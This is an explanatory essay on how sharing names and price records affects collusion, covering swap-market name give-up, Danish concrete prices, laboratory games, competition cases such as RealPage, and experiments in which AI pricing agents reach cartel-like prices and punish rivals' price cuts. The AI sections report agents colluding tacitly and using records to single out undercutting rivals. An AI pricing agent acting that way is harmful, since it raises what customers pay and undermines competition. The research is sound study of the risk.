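In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments, usually a fixed rate for a variable one. Some trading platforms matched buyers and sellers anonymously and then told each side who the other was, a practice called name give-up. Traders need the name when the other side might fail to pay, but for many swaps a clearing house now stands between the two sides and takes on that risk.

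In its *Class Action Complaint* (2015), the Public School Teachers' Pension and Retirement Fund of Chicago alleged that large dealers used name give-up to police a market split between dealers and investors, and that they boycotted three platforms open to both. In a 2017 ruling reported by Courthouse News, a federal judge found it "entirely plausible" that the dealers had coordinated against the new platforms. The ruling let the claims go forward but did not decide whether they were true. A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit (2024), rejected similar boycott claims about US government bonds because the plaintiffs had not plausibly shown an agreement between dealers.

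The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US swaps, collected further accusations for its rule *Post-Trade Name Give-Up on Swap Execution Facilities* (2020). Citadel Securities, then a new dealer in the market, told the regulator that some established dealers had asked platforms to cancel completed trades after learning that Citadel was on the other side.

The Financial Services Forum, which opposed the ban, described a related use of names as ordinary risk management. If a dealer often sees a client's name on the platforms where dealers trade among themselves, it can quote that client a worse price when the client asks for one directly. According to the Forum, the dealer is covering a real cost, because the client competes for the same trades that the dealer needs to offset its risk. But the client still gets a worse price in one place for having traded in another, and an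 outsider would find it hard to tell this apart from a punishment.

The regulator banned name give-up for swaps that are traded anonymously and go to a clearing house. The ban took effect in November 2020 for swaps that must trade on these platforms and in July 2021 for the rest. The regulator did not establish how common retaliation had been, but argued that the ban would reduce the opportunity for anticompetitive behaviour, however widespread such behaviour was. Brian Quintenz, a commissioner at the regulator, voted for the ban but worried in a *Supporting Statement* (2020) about outlawing a practice that the market had developed by itself.

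Evidence on the ban's effects is thin. The data firm Clarus, in *Anonymous Trading on SEFs* (2020), found little change in weekly trading volumes in the first weeks of the ban. Volume is a weak test of whether names supported collusion, because a dealer cartel would show up in the spread customers pay. The early figures also covered only the first group of swaps. The regulator planned its own studies for July 2021 and July 2023.

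### What traders lose without names

The dealers' main objection to anonymous trading was adverse selection, the risk of trading mostly with people who know something the dealer does not. Suppose a dealer makes $1 on a trade with an ordinary customer and loses $3 to an informed trader, one who correctly expects the price to move. If one customer in ten is informed, the dealer earns 60 cents per trade on average. If one in four is informed, the dealer breaks even. A dealer that can see names can offer informed traders worse terms or avoid them, but when trading is anonymous it must charge everyone more or trade less. JPMorgan predicted that dealers would pull back from the swap platforms.

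Research on stock trading supports part of this argument. Reiss and Werner cite a study by Barclay, Hendershott and McCormick that concluded anonymous venues attracted informed traders in Nasdaq stocks. Trades there had a larger lasting effect on prices than trades with named dealers.

The swaps regulator, however, cites five studies of share trading which found that hiding names after a trade made it easier to trade without moving the price, possibly because names also let others guess what a trader will do next and trade before them. One study found the largest benefits for small stocks and for stocks in which a few firms did most of the trading. The regulator thought such stocks were more like swaps. Stock exchanges have disagreed about which effect matters more. Korea began to display traders' identities in 1999, while Paris, Tokyo and Australia stopped doing so between 2001 and 2005.

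These markets could hide names without much loss to traders, because one share of a company is as good as another and a clearing house guarantees many swaps. A customer who hires a delivery agent has no such protection if the parcel goes missing, and would lose far more by not knowing which agent had it.

### Concrete prices in Denmark

In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping that transparency would lower prices. Within a year, the average prices of those grades rose by 15–20% (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997, *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case*).

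Albæk and colleagues found little evidence that a recovery in demand or a shortage of capacity explained the rise. They concluded that publication had probably weakened competition. They only compared a single industry before and after the change, so a cause they missed may account for part of the increase.

Concrete makers could easily identify one another, but they lacked reliable information about the discounts that rivals gave to individual customers. The published figures made price cuts easier to trace, which helps a cartel even when firms' identities are already known.

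The authority could have published a regional average instead. Builders could still have judged whether a quote was high, but a firm would have found it harder to tell which rival had cut its price. It is uncertain whether that would have kept prices down. In a region with only two suppliers, each could have subtracted its own sales and worked out what the other had charged.

### Strangers in the laboratory

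In the laboratory experiment reported in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future* (2009), Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari changed what participants knew about one another and kept everything else the same. They put participants in groups of four and paired them at random in each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. After each round there was a 95% chance of another.

In the basic version of Camera and Casari's experiment, participants saw only what their current partner did and never learned which of the other three group members it was. They still cooperated roughly 60% of the time. In a second version, everyone could see what others in the group had done, but without identifiers, and cooperation did not improve. When Camera and Casari added identifiers to these histories, cooperation rose to about 80%.

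A list of past actions was therefore of little use until participants could connect it to individuals. The Danish concrete firms had the opposite problem, since they knew who their rivals were but not what those rivals charged. A registry of only names or only prices could still complete a cartel's information if its members already had the other.

Cooperation also rose in another version, where participants stayed anonymous but could pay to reduce their partner's earnings as soon as they saw the partner's choice. An agent could do something similar without an identifier if it could punish a rival before the encounter ended, for instance by outbidding it on the same job.

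The 60% figure shows that cooperation can survive without names, at least in groups of four, where a player who cheats is soon affected if the others stop cooperating. The experiment doesn't show what would happen among hundreds of anonymous agents.

Better information about individual rivals can also make a market more competitive. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had groups of four participants act as firms that choose how much to produce. Those who learned more about the quantities and profits of individual rivals competed harder.

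Imitation may explain this. All the firms receive the same price, so the one that produces most also earns most, as long as the price is above cost. If the price is $15 and each unit costs $10, a firm that sells 30 units makes $150 and one that sells 20 makes $100. The smaller firm may copy the larger one's output, and the price falls as more firms do the same.

Theo Offerman, Jan Potters and Joep Sonnemans separated the two kinds of information in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (2002), with three firms in each market. Participants who saw each rival's quantity but not its profit tended to collude more, which suggests that some followed the example of a rival that limited its output. When they also saw each rival's profit, some markets became highly competitive. Publishing individual profits may therefore weaken a cartel, but only if its members copy whoever earns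 the most.

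## How AI agents behave when they can recognise one another

An identifier helps a cartel only if some agent would use it to punish a rival. Experimenters can test this more directly with AI agents than with people, because they can copy a market mid-game, force one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compare how its rival behaves in the two versions.

### One forced price cut

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) applies this test to markets with two sellers. Suppose both charge $1.81. In the copy, one seller has to cut its price by 10%, to $1.63, for a single period. If its rival then charges $1.63 in the copy but still charges $1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the full cut, and its response is 1.

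A seller that lowers its price slightly after a rival's price cut is not necessarily punishing the rival. The two sellers' products are imperfect substitutes, so a seller that cares only about its current profit will lower its price by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and the original cut is unprofitable.

Q-learners, simple programs that learn how much each price is worth by trying all of them many times, passed the test. They answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the seller that had cut first lost money. Of nine language models that had instructions but no training in the market, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It answered with cuts 1.01 times as large, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have made cuts 0.37 times as large. GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

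Several of the other models wrote about price wars in their reasoning but never started one. This offers limited reassurance, because a principal can instruct its agent to punish price cuts. When Tran and Yu told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut by charging the competitive price for a period, it answered a rival's cut with one 1.72 times as large.

Training can also produce punishment without anyone asking for it. Tran and Yu trained a very small language model by trial and error against different rivals, then paired it with a copy of itself:

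- After training against copies of itself, the model charged a fixed markup close to the competitive one and ignored its rival.
- After training against a rival that always copied its last price, it charged twice its cost and still ignored cuts.
- After training against a rival that often undercut it, it usually charged well above the competitive price and matched cuts.

Only the last kind of training produced enforcement, and only in four of nine runs, two of them narrowly. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Even in the successful runs, the deterrent was weak. In a test, price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money.

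None of the language models discovered that a long price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting altogether, because they hardly ever tried one. Q-learners discovered this in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about 30 times as much experience. Tran and Yu tested mostly small language models, and GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest available, so newer pricing agents may punish undercutting more often.

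### Why high prices are weak evidence

Two of these trained pairs charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, although one pair ignored price cuts and the other matched them. A seller that cut its price by 10% gained 39% of one period's competitive profit in the first pair but lost 18% in the second. Hiding names could not weaken punishment in the first pair, because a seller that cut its price was not punished and would have kept the gain.

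Some high prices come from a poor grasp of the market. Tran and Yu restated prices in a currency unit worth a tenth as much, which should multiply every price by ten and change nothing else. In six of seven tests with open models, prices moved relative to the competitive level. The agents seem to have anchored on numbers in their instructions.

Earlier evidence of punishment relied on prices that moved together. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model they had told to care only about the current period, so the pattern alone is not enough to show punishment.

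Fish and colleagues also reset some markets to an earlier point and inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's notes. The agent then charged more. Concern about a price war can therefore keep prices up even if no rival would start one, as long as no agent tests this by cutting its price. Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Under the instructions that had produced the highest prices with GPT-4, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price.

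### What happens when an agent cannot see its rival's prices

Keppo and colleagues tested whether agents need price records to keep prices high. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents that could see each other's past prices settled at about $1.80, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. When one of them could see only its own history, the average price fell to $1.58, or 7% above the competitive price.

In one run, for example, the agent without its rival's history held its price at $1.60 and did not respond when the other tried higher prices. The better-informed agent found that its rival's price never moved and settled just below it, at $1.55. This fits the first section's account of tracing, in which a seller can deter only the price cuts it can detect.

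With GPT-5-mini, the price fell by about the same amount but from a much higher level, from 57% above the competitive price to 42% above it, so most of the markup remained. Keppo and colleagues also took the data away from only one agent, which gave its rival an unusual chance to exploit the difference. Closing a public registry would take the data away from every agent, so none would have that advantage.

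*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that some groups of language-model agents priced close to the monopoly level and others at the competitive level, depending on how their operators had set them up. The competitive groups had summarised price histories and could see rivals' prices, and these features appeared to make it harder to coordinate on a high price. An agent that can see a rival's price can use it as easily to undercut the rival as to match it.

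Adding sellers also weakened collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, though perhaps by less than their headline figures indicate. They measure every market against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though competition should push prices lower when there are more sellers. The last two columns below show the results of applying their demand formula to each number of sellers.

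| Sellers | Final price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price for that many sellers | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

By this measure, five sellers still charged about 15% too much, although they never settled on a stable price. Three sellers charged $2.00, exactly what a monopolist owning all three products would charge. That may be a coincidence, since it is also a round number and twice their cost, the same markup that Tran and Yu's trained agents chose. Keppo and colleagues did not force any price cuts, so their results do not show which of these prices depended on punishment.

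### Replacing an agent that has a shared past

Closing a registry would remove the record kept outside the agents but leave their own notes intact. A pilot experiment in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) went further and removed an agent's entire past by replacing the agent. Pairs of agents based on GPT-6-Luna set prices for 30 periods, and three of the five markets became collusive. Each market then ran for ten more periods in three versions.

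| Agents replaced | Periods in which both prices stayed in the collusive range |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30 of 30 |
| One | 9 of 30 |
| Both | 1 of 30 |

Collusion seems to have depended on what the two agents had learned about each other. Customers did not benefit when it ended. The new agents opened near the highest price the instructions allowed, which was above the monopoly price, so coordination broke down because prices rose. The pilot covered only three markets for ten periods each, which was too little to show whether competition would have returned later.

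None of the two-seller experiments can show what an identifier adds, because each seller already knows who cut the price. Testing this requires more agents and some doubt about who is who.

### Labels that divide a group

A registry entry might place an agent in a group, for example by showing which company's model it runs on. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested how such labels affect agents that share a goal. They put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families into two games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with three-quarters of the vote. In the other, they voted members out until a small group remained. Each agent voted in every round and sent a message to two others of its choice.

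Del Giudice and colleagues changed only whether agents could see each other's model family; the agents could tell individuals apart in every version. Agents gained nothing by favouring their own family, but they split along family lines when the labels were visible. The match between family and the groups of agents who agreed with one another, measured from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), was at most 0.08 without labels and between 0.24 and 0.76 with them. With labels, the success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and decisions took about 30% more rounds.

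The models were responding to the labels rather than recognising their relatives' writing style. When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the labels, the agents mostly divided along the false ones. Meaningless colour names had a similar effect.

Displaying the supplier in the registry might therefore make it harder for a cartel to agree when its members use different suppliers, and easier when they all use the same one. These are guesses, since the agents had no money at stake and nobody could profit by cheating.

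A truthful label could also help an agent choose whom to collude with. Keppo and colleagues found that a language model paired with a Q-learner never settled on a stable high price, and prices ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. An agent that knew which rivals were Q-learners could avoid trying to collude with them.

### Names that help cheats

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) found that giving agents individual identifiers can also reduce cooperation. In its experiments, 32 agents repeatedly chose partners and played a prisoner's dilemma, learning from their own payoffs. An agent could see a partner's last one, five or ten moves, and in half of the versions it also saw a number that identified the partner.

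When agents saw one past move and the number, both players cooperated in less than 30% of encounters, significantly less often than without the number. When they saw five or ten past moves, both cooperated in more than 50% of encounters, and the number no longer made a significant difference.

Son and colleagues attribute this to what a cheat can learn about its partners. Some agents always cooperate, while others cooperate but retaliate against a partner that has cheated. The two look alike after one friendly move, so a cheat that picks a friendly partner risks retaliation. If agents have identifying numbers, the cheat can find one that never retaliates and keep going back to it. The victim's task is harder because it has to learn to retaliate against each cheat that picks it, and there may be several.

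The same could happen in a cartel. A delivery agent that knew which rivals never retaliated could undercut only those. A registry would then help it choose victims as well as help the victims recognise it. Son and colleagues' agents learned slowly, from experience with each numbered partner, but a language model would not need that experience if it could read a rival's full record at their first meeting.

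Identifiability had the opposite effect in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Groups of five played a video game in which they earned points by picking apples, but the apples grew only if somebody spent time cleaning a river. In one version, every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the second version, the other players all looked the same and their contributions were hidden.

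Human participants (120 in total) and groups of trained AI agents cleaned more, and earned more, when players were identifiable. The human result is stronger evidence that visibility matters, because Hughes and colleagues had built a concern for reputation into the AI agents. An agent lost points in training if it cleaned less than the group average, and far fewer points if it cleaned more. In the anonymous version, it received scrambled information about what others had done, so this motive could not work properly. For both people and agents, names and contribution records disappeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

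Identifiable players also took turns at the river, and groups that did this more often had higher earnings. Members of bidding rings often take turns winning contracts, which is easier to arrange when everyone can see whose turn it is.

### Records about strangers

Community enforcement depends on agents acting on the record of a rival they have never met. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five small open models do this. Each agent played one round of a prisoner's dilemma against a stranger and saw the stranger's public score, between −5 and 5, with a short history. Models trained to reason before answering cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. For ordinary models the difference was 37 points.

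Agents also cooperated slightly more when told that later partners would see what they did, by 12 points for reasoning models and 4 for the others. In these experiments, a partner's reputation affected the agents much more than their own did. A cartel needs both effects, because its members must be willing to punish a rival with a bad record and must want to avoid getting one themselves.

The score had the same flaw as the first-order records described earlier. An agent gained a point whenever it cooperated and lost one whenever it defected, even if it defected to punish a cheat. Reasoning models also sometimes exploited agents with high scores, defecting more against a stranger with a score of 5 than against one with a score of 4 when nobody would see the result.

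Jung and colleagues also simulated societies of five anonymous agents, which saw only the total numbers of cooperative and selfish moves in earlier games. Adding agents told to keep cooperating made the other reasoning agents cooperate more. They did not run this simulation with named agents, so it does not show whether anonymity increased or reduced cooperation.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect of reputation. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme, and invested money with one another. In the full version, agents assessed themselves and their partners in writing, passed on gossip, and decided whom to deal with again. Ren and colleagues then removed parts of the system.

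| Cooperation in the last five rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

When agents had reputations, the cooperative ones formed a cluster and cut off the selfish ones. A cartel could use a similar refusal to deal against a member that breaks the agreement. Gossip added little once agents had assessed their own partners. Ren and colleagues measured the tone of gossip in the energy-saving game and found that about 90% of it was positive, whereas a cartel would need complaints to build a blacklist.

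Agents in every version remembered their own encounters, so the comparison was not between a market with names and one without. The full version added requests for agents to judge others, think about their own standing, and reconsider each relationship. Some of the improvement may have come from these reminders that reputation matters.

Reputation did much worse in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of encouraging cooperation. Six language models played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. Tewolde's later account for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives the average scores on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

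| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| A single encounter, with no help | 0.07 |
| New partners, with each partner's recent history | 0.32 |
| New partners, with their history and that of their past partners | 0.23 |
| The same partner every time | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can choose moves for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each player's moves | 0.80 |

Seeing a stranger's record helped agents about half as much as having a continuing relationship. A longer record lowered the score, although in theory it should have helped by letting an agent distinguish punishment from cheating. Tewolde suggests that the extra history was a distraction. The models' written reasoning showed more uncertainty about other players when they used reputation than under any other arrangement.

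They also had no agreed rule for judging a record, which may partly explain why this study's results differ from those of Ren and colleagues. A cartel would have such a rule, and its list would need only one flag for each offender. The low scores are therefore better evidence about raw histories than about blacklists. Tewolde also warns that the scores apply to particular versions of each arrangement and that other designs could change the ranking.

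### A label, a name and a history

These results look contradictory until one separates what each experiment changed.

| Study | What changed | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Del Giudice and colleagues | Model-family labels; agents could always tell individuals apart | Lower |
| Son and colleagues | An individual identifier | Lower with one past move; no clear change with five or ten |
| Hughes and colleagues | Identifiers and contribution records together | Higher |
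| Jung and colleagues | A stranger's score | Higher towards those with good scores |
| Ren and colleagues | Prompts to form and use reputations | Much higher |
| Tewolde and colleagues | A stranger's history | Somewhat higher |

A label or name contains no information about how an agent has behaved, and it can split a group or help a cheat find an easy victim. Cooperation rose in the studies where agents learned something about others' past behaviour, though how much it rose depended on how easily they could interpret this information.

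Son and colleagues found that a long history can make a name unnecessary, which seems to conflict with Camera and Casari's experiment on people, in which histories helped only when they carried identifiers. The difference is that Son and colleagues showed each agent the past moves of its current partner, whereas Camera and Casari's participants needed identifiers to tell which moves were their partner's.

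Somebody has to link each record to the right agent, but another agent reading the record does not need to know that agent's name. A registry could hide its identifiers, report only that the current bidder undercut the others last week, and still give a cartel the information it needs to punish that bidder.

Most of these experiments do not measure collusion. In the river game, the same five players clean the river and eat the apples, whereas a cartel's members profit by charging their customers more. Those customers can respond by buying less or finding another seller, and new sellers who are not part of the agreement may enter the market. Tewolde lists collusion that harms third parties among the questions the group is still studying.

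A language model that cooperates readily in a prisoner's dilemma may hold back in a market if it recognises the arrangement as a cartel. When Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion to two patient GPT-5-mini agents, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. The cooperation experiments show that agents can change their behaviour in response to a record, but not how often pricing agents would do so to protect a high price.

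### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have given pricing or bidding agents a registry and then taken it away. The nearest studies vary other things. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), for instance, changes whether sellers can chat, which models they use and what pressure they face. *Sticky Collusion* points out a further problem with that auction. Each seller has one item to sell per round, so it gains nothing by undercutting the others, and punishment has nothing to deter.

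A proper test needs a market in which undercutting pays and rivals rarely meet again. Suppose that 60 delivery agents bid for jobs, and each round sorts them at random into groups of three. An agent that undercuts the other two takes the whole group's profit for that round instead of a third of it. From then on, it loses its third whenever it meets an agent that knows what it did. If that happens with probability p in each round, holding back pays when

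δ/(1 − δ) × p × 1/3 ≥ 2/3, which gives δ ≥ 2/(2 + p)

If every agent can look up the undercut, p is 1 and collusion requires a δ of at least 0.67. If only the two victims remember it, the offender meets at least one of them in about 7% of rounds, and δ must be at least 0.97. Experimenters could tell the agents to value next round's profit at 75% of this round's (δ = 0.75). Keppo and colleagues gave their agents a similar instruction, with a figure of 95%. At 75%, collusion should be possible with a shared record but not with the victims' memories alone. A rough calculation suggests that even a price war passed from agent to agent would spread too slowly to deter anyone.

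The experimenters would run the same market with different registries:

| What agents can look up | What the version tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and bidders are anonymous | How high prices go without recognition |
| Names only | Whether victims' own memories are enough |
| Past prices without names | Whether agents can use a record they cannot link to a rival |
| Names and past prices | The full effect of a shared record |
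| Names and customer ratings | Whether an ordinary reputation score helps a cartel |

Experiments should leave the registry out of some markets from the start and remove it from others after prices have risen. Agents that have already learned to charge a high price may continue out of habit, so results from the second group could understate the registry's role in creating the collusion.

Prices would show whether customers gained from the change. To find out why, the experimenters could copy each market and force one undercut, as Tran and Yu did, then watch the agents that had not been undercut. If those agents bid low against the offender but kept their prices high against everyone else, they would be using the record to enforce a cartel. If prices fell generally, the agents would be punishing the undercut without using identities to target the offender.

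Shuffling the names in the registry would be another check, similar to the one Del Giudice and colleagues used. If the registry listed an innocent agent as the one that undercut, and the others punished that agent, they must have relied on the record. If they punished the real offender instead, they would have recognised it some other way, perhaps from its bidding style, and hiding its name would not protect it.

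## How competition law treats shared blacklists and reputation data

Competitors can have good reasons to share information about those they deal with. Delivery firms may want to warn one another about customers who never pay. A cartel could similarly circulate the names of members that cut their prices. In the United States, both kinds of list fall under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two old Supreme Court cases, one about lumber and one about cement, show how judges distinguish a warning from a blacklist.

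### Lumber and cement

Retail lumber dealers in seven eastern states and Washington DC objected to wholesalers who sold directly to consumers, so their associations sent members a confidential "Official Report" that named these wholesalers. Members who learned of a direct sale were supposed to report it at once, if possible with the railway car number, the buyer's name, and the date and place of delivery. In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court upheld an order against the reports.

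The US Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy from the regular circulation of the names and the history of conflict between retailers and wholesalers. It did so even though the retailers had not agreed to boycott the listed wholesalers and nobody penalised members that kept buying from them. People in the trade commonly called the lists blacklists, and the associations' lawyers came close to admitting the lists' purpose.

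The court accepted that any one retailer could stop buying from a wholesaler for its own reasons. But the report also deterred retailers with "no personal grievance" against the wholesaler from buying from it. This is community enforcement, because a wholesaler that took a customer from one retailer risked losing the business of hundreds of others.

About six months later, the court applied the same reasoning to trade unions that published "we don't patronize" lists. It held in *Lawlor v. Loewe* (1915) that circulating such a list can be illegal even if nobody has agreed to obey it. Those involved must have combined with a view to joint action, and the list must be meant to restrain trade and actually restrain it.

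The court reached the opposite result in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Every month, 19 manufacturers told one another which customers were at least two months behind on their bills, and how much each owed. They also shared details of contracts that let a builder buy as much cement as a particular construction job needed at a maximum price, without obliging it to buy any. A builder could sign with several manufacturers for the same job and, if the market price rose, take the full amount from each at the old price.

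To prevent this, the manufacturers' association sent inspectors to building sites and told members what they found. In 1920 the inspectors identified 1,392 padded contracts, which covered more than 3.5 million barrels of cement that the jobs did not need. Manufacturers cut back 978 of these contracts, cancelling about 2 million barrels, and apparently left the other 414 alone. This fits the court's finding that each manufacturer was free to act on the information or ignore it.

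| | Lumber | Cement |
|---|---|---|
| Who was on the list | Wholesalers competing with the retailers | Customers |
| What the list recorded | Direct sales to consumers | Unpaid bills and padded contracts |
| Purpose, according to the court | To keep wholesalers out of the retail trade | To prevent fraud and bad debts |
| Express agreement on how to respond | None | None |
| Did the court infer an agreement? | Yes | No |

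Neither the lumber retailers nor the cement makers had expressly agreed on how to respond to the information they shared. The court still inferred an agreement among the retailers from what their list contained and why they circulated it, so a cartel could not protect itself just by telling its members that they may ignore such a list. A retailer could do little with the news that a wholesaler had sold to someone else's customer except punish the wholesaler, whereas a cement maker could use news of an unpaid bill to protect itself.

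The cement ruling is a less reliable guide to whether competitors may share prices. The manufacturers also told one another how much stock they held and what prices they had charged on completed job contracts. The court allowed this even if it tended to make prices uniform, but three justices dissented, and the government had not alleged an agreement on prices. US enforcers are now much more suspicious of similar exchanges.

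### Expulsion from a shared service

Competitors that run a registry together could also punish a price-cutter by removing it. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court considered a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops that had expelled Pacific without giving a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices as members but lost a yearly rebate, which had last been about $10,000, or roughly 0.13% of its sales.

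The court refused to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal. That treatment is appropriate only if the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need. Otherwise, a court has to weigh the actual effects. The lack of a hearing made no difference. The court also recognised that a cooperative needs rules. Northwest said it had expelled Pacific for not reporting a change of ownership, and a rule requiring such reports could help a cooperative check its members' credit.

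Removal from a registry that few buyers consult would resemble the loss of Pacific's rebate. If most buyers' agents refused to deal with unlisted sellers, removal could put a seller out of business. Competitors that controlled such a registry would face a much greater legal risk if they expelled a seller for cutting its prices than if they expelled one for fraud.

### Which records competitors may exchange

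The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without agreeing on a plan. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explain when exchanging information can break the rule. They took effect on 21 July 2023, according to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023).

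According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines*, Article 101 applies if firms exchange commercially sensitive information, such as prices, costs or production, that is likely to influence a competitor's commercial strategy. One example is information that reduces uncertainty about a competitor's recent or future actions. The article applies whether or not the firms benefit from the exchange.

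Three features of the data affect the risk:

- **Individual or aggregated.** An average is safer as long as nobody can work out any one firm's figures from it, as two concrete suppliers in the same Danish region could have done.
- **Recent or old.** Older data are less likely to influence current decisions. The guidelines set no fixed age at which data become harmless, because this depends on the market, including how often prices change. A month-old price may reveal little about an agent that reprices every hour.
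- **Public or private.** Data are genuinely public only if customers and outside firms can obtain them as easily and cheaply as the competitors that exchange them. Raw blockchain records would probably pass this test. A service that worked out which wallet belonged to which shop, and sold the results only to sellers, might not.

Restricting firms to old data does less to stop them from punishing cheaters than to stop them from coordinating on current prices. Suppose one of three charger shops secretly offers a discount and takes all the sales for a year before the other two find out. The condition in the first section still applies, with a year as the period. Collusion can hold if a dollar next year is worth at least 67 cents today, which it easily is at an interest rate of 5%. The delay would protect customers more in a market where sellers often leave within a year.

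### The RealPage settlement

RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the lawsuit alleged that landlords supplied confidential data, such as the rents on signed leases, and that the software used these data to price competing landlords' apartments. It also alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to align their pricing by adopting the software, although each had its own contract with RealPage.

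RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different limits for different kinds of data:

| Data | What RealPage may do |
|---|---|
| A landlord's own data | Use them to recommend that landlord's rents |
| Public data, such as advertised rents | Use them to recommend any landlord's rents |
| Other landlords' confidential data | Train models on them if they are at least 12 months old and not from a current lease; use them to calculate recommendations only in narrow exceptions |

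Under the settlement, RealPage generally may not show one landlord another's confidential data, even if the data are old, anonymous or combined with other data. It also may not discourage landlords from rejecting its recommendations. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the Justice Department can extend that period by up to 18 months.

A landlord may still use the software to record why it rejected a recommended rent. If competing landlords could read that record, they would have something close to a list of deviations. The settlement should prevent this because its definition of sensitive information covers each landlord's pricing strategy and software settings.

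The definition of public data includes any asking rent that a landlord quotes to a "natural person" who reasonably appears to be a prospective renter. A quote to an AI agent would not obviously qualify, unless the same rent was also available to the general public.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. In a separate class action by renters, a court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

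Other cases against RealPage continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states argues the federal deal does not end their claims. The District of Columbia's lawsuit will no longer go to trial in March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

In July 2026 the US Department of Justice also proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. Under the *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), information does not become confidential merely because it must be bought from a third party. This seems more permissive than the EU's test, which considers the cost of access. Information from a paid service that analysed public payment records might therefore count as public under a US settlement of this kind but as private in the EU.

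Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, called the RealPage deal a "sham settlement". Common Dreams quotes Hepner as responding to the announcement, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" That is correct if landlords have agreed to fix prices, because using public data does not make such an agreement legal. But sellers can also use public data to react to one another without any agreement, and the settlement allows RealPage to use such data.

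### Three uses of a registry

A registry in which customers rate delivery agents for punctuality should raise few problems, because the ratings come from customers instead of competitors and help other customers choose. The risk would rise if the agents' owners agreed to post false reviews of a price-cutter, or if each rating also showed what the customer had paid.

Sellers that use a registry to flag a price-cutter are in much the same position as the lumber dealers. Suppose delivery agents mark any rival that bids below $10, and other agents check for the mark before deciding how to treat that rival. The list records competitive behaviour, and agents that lost nothing to the low bid join in the punishment. A court could infer an agreement even if the registry's terms said every agent was free to ignore the marks. Automating the reports would not help the owners if they had knowingly set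 up their agents to send and use them.

The agents would probably punish the price-cutter by underbidding it, whereas the lumber retailers stopped buying from a wholesaler. Underbidding would look less like a boycott, but the list would still be evidence of a conspiracy to fix prices.

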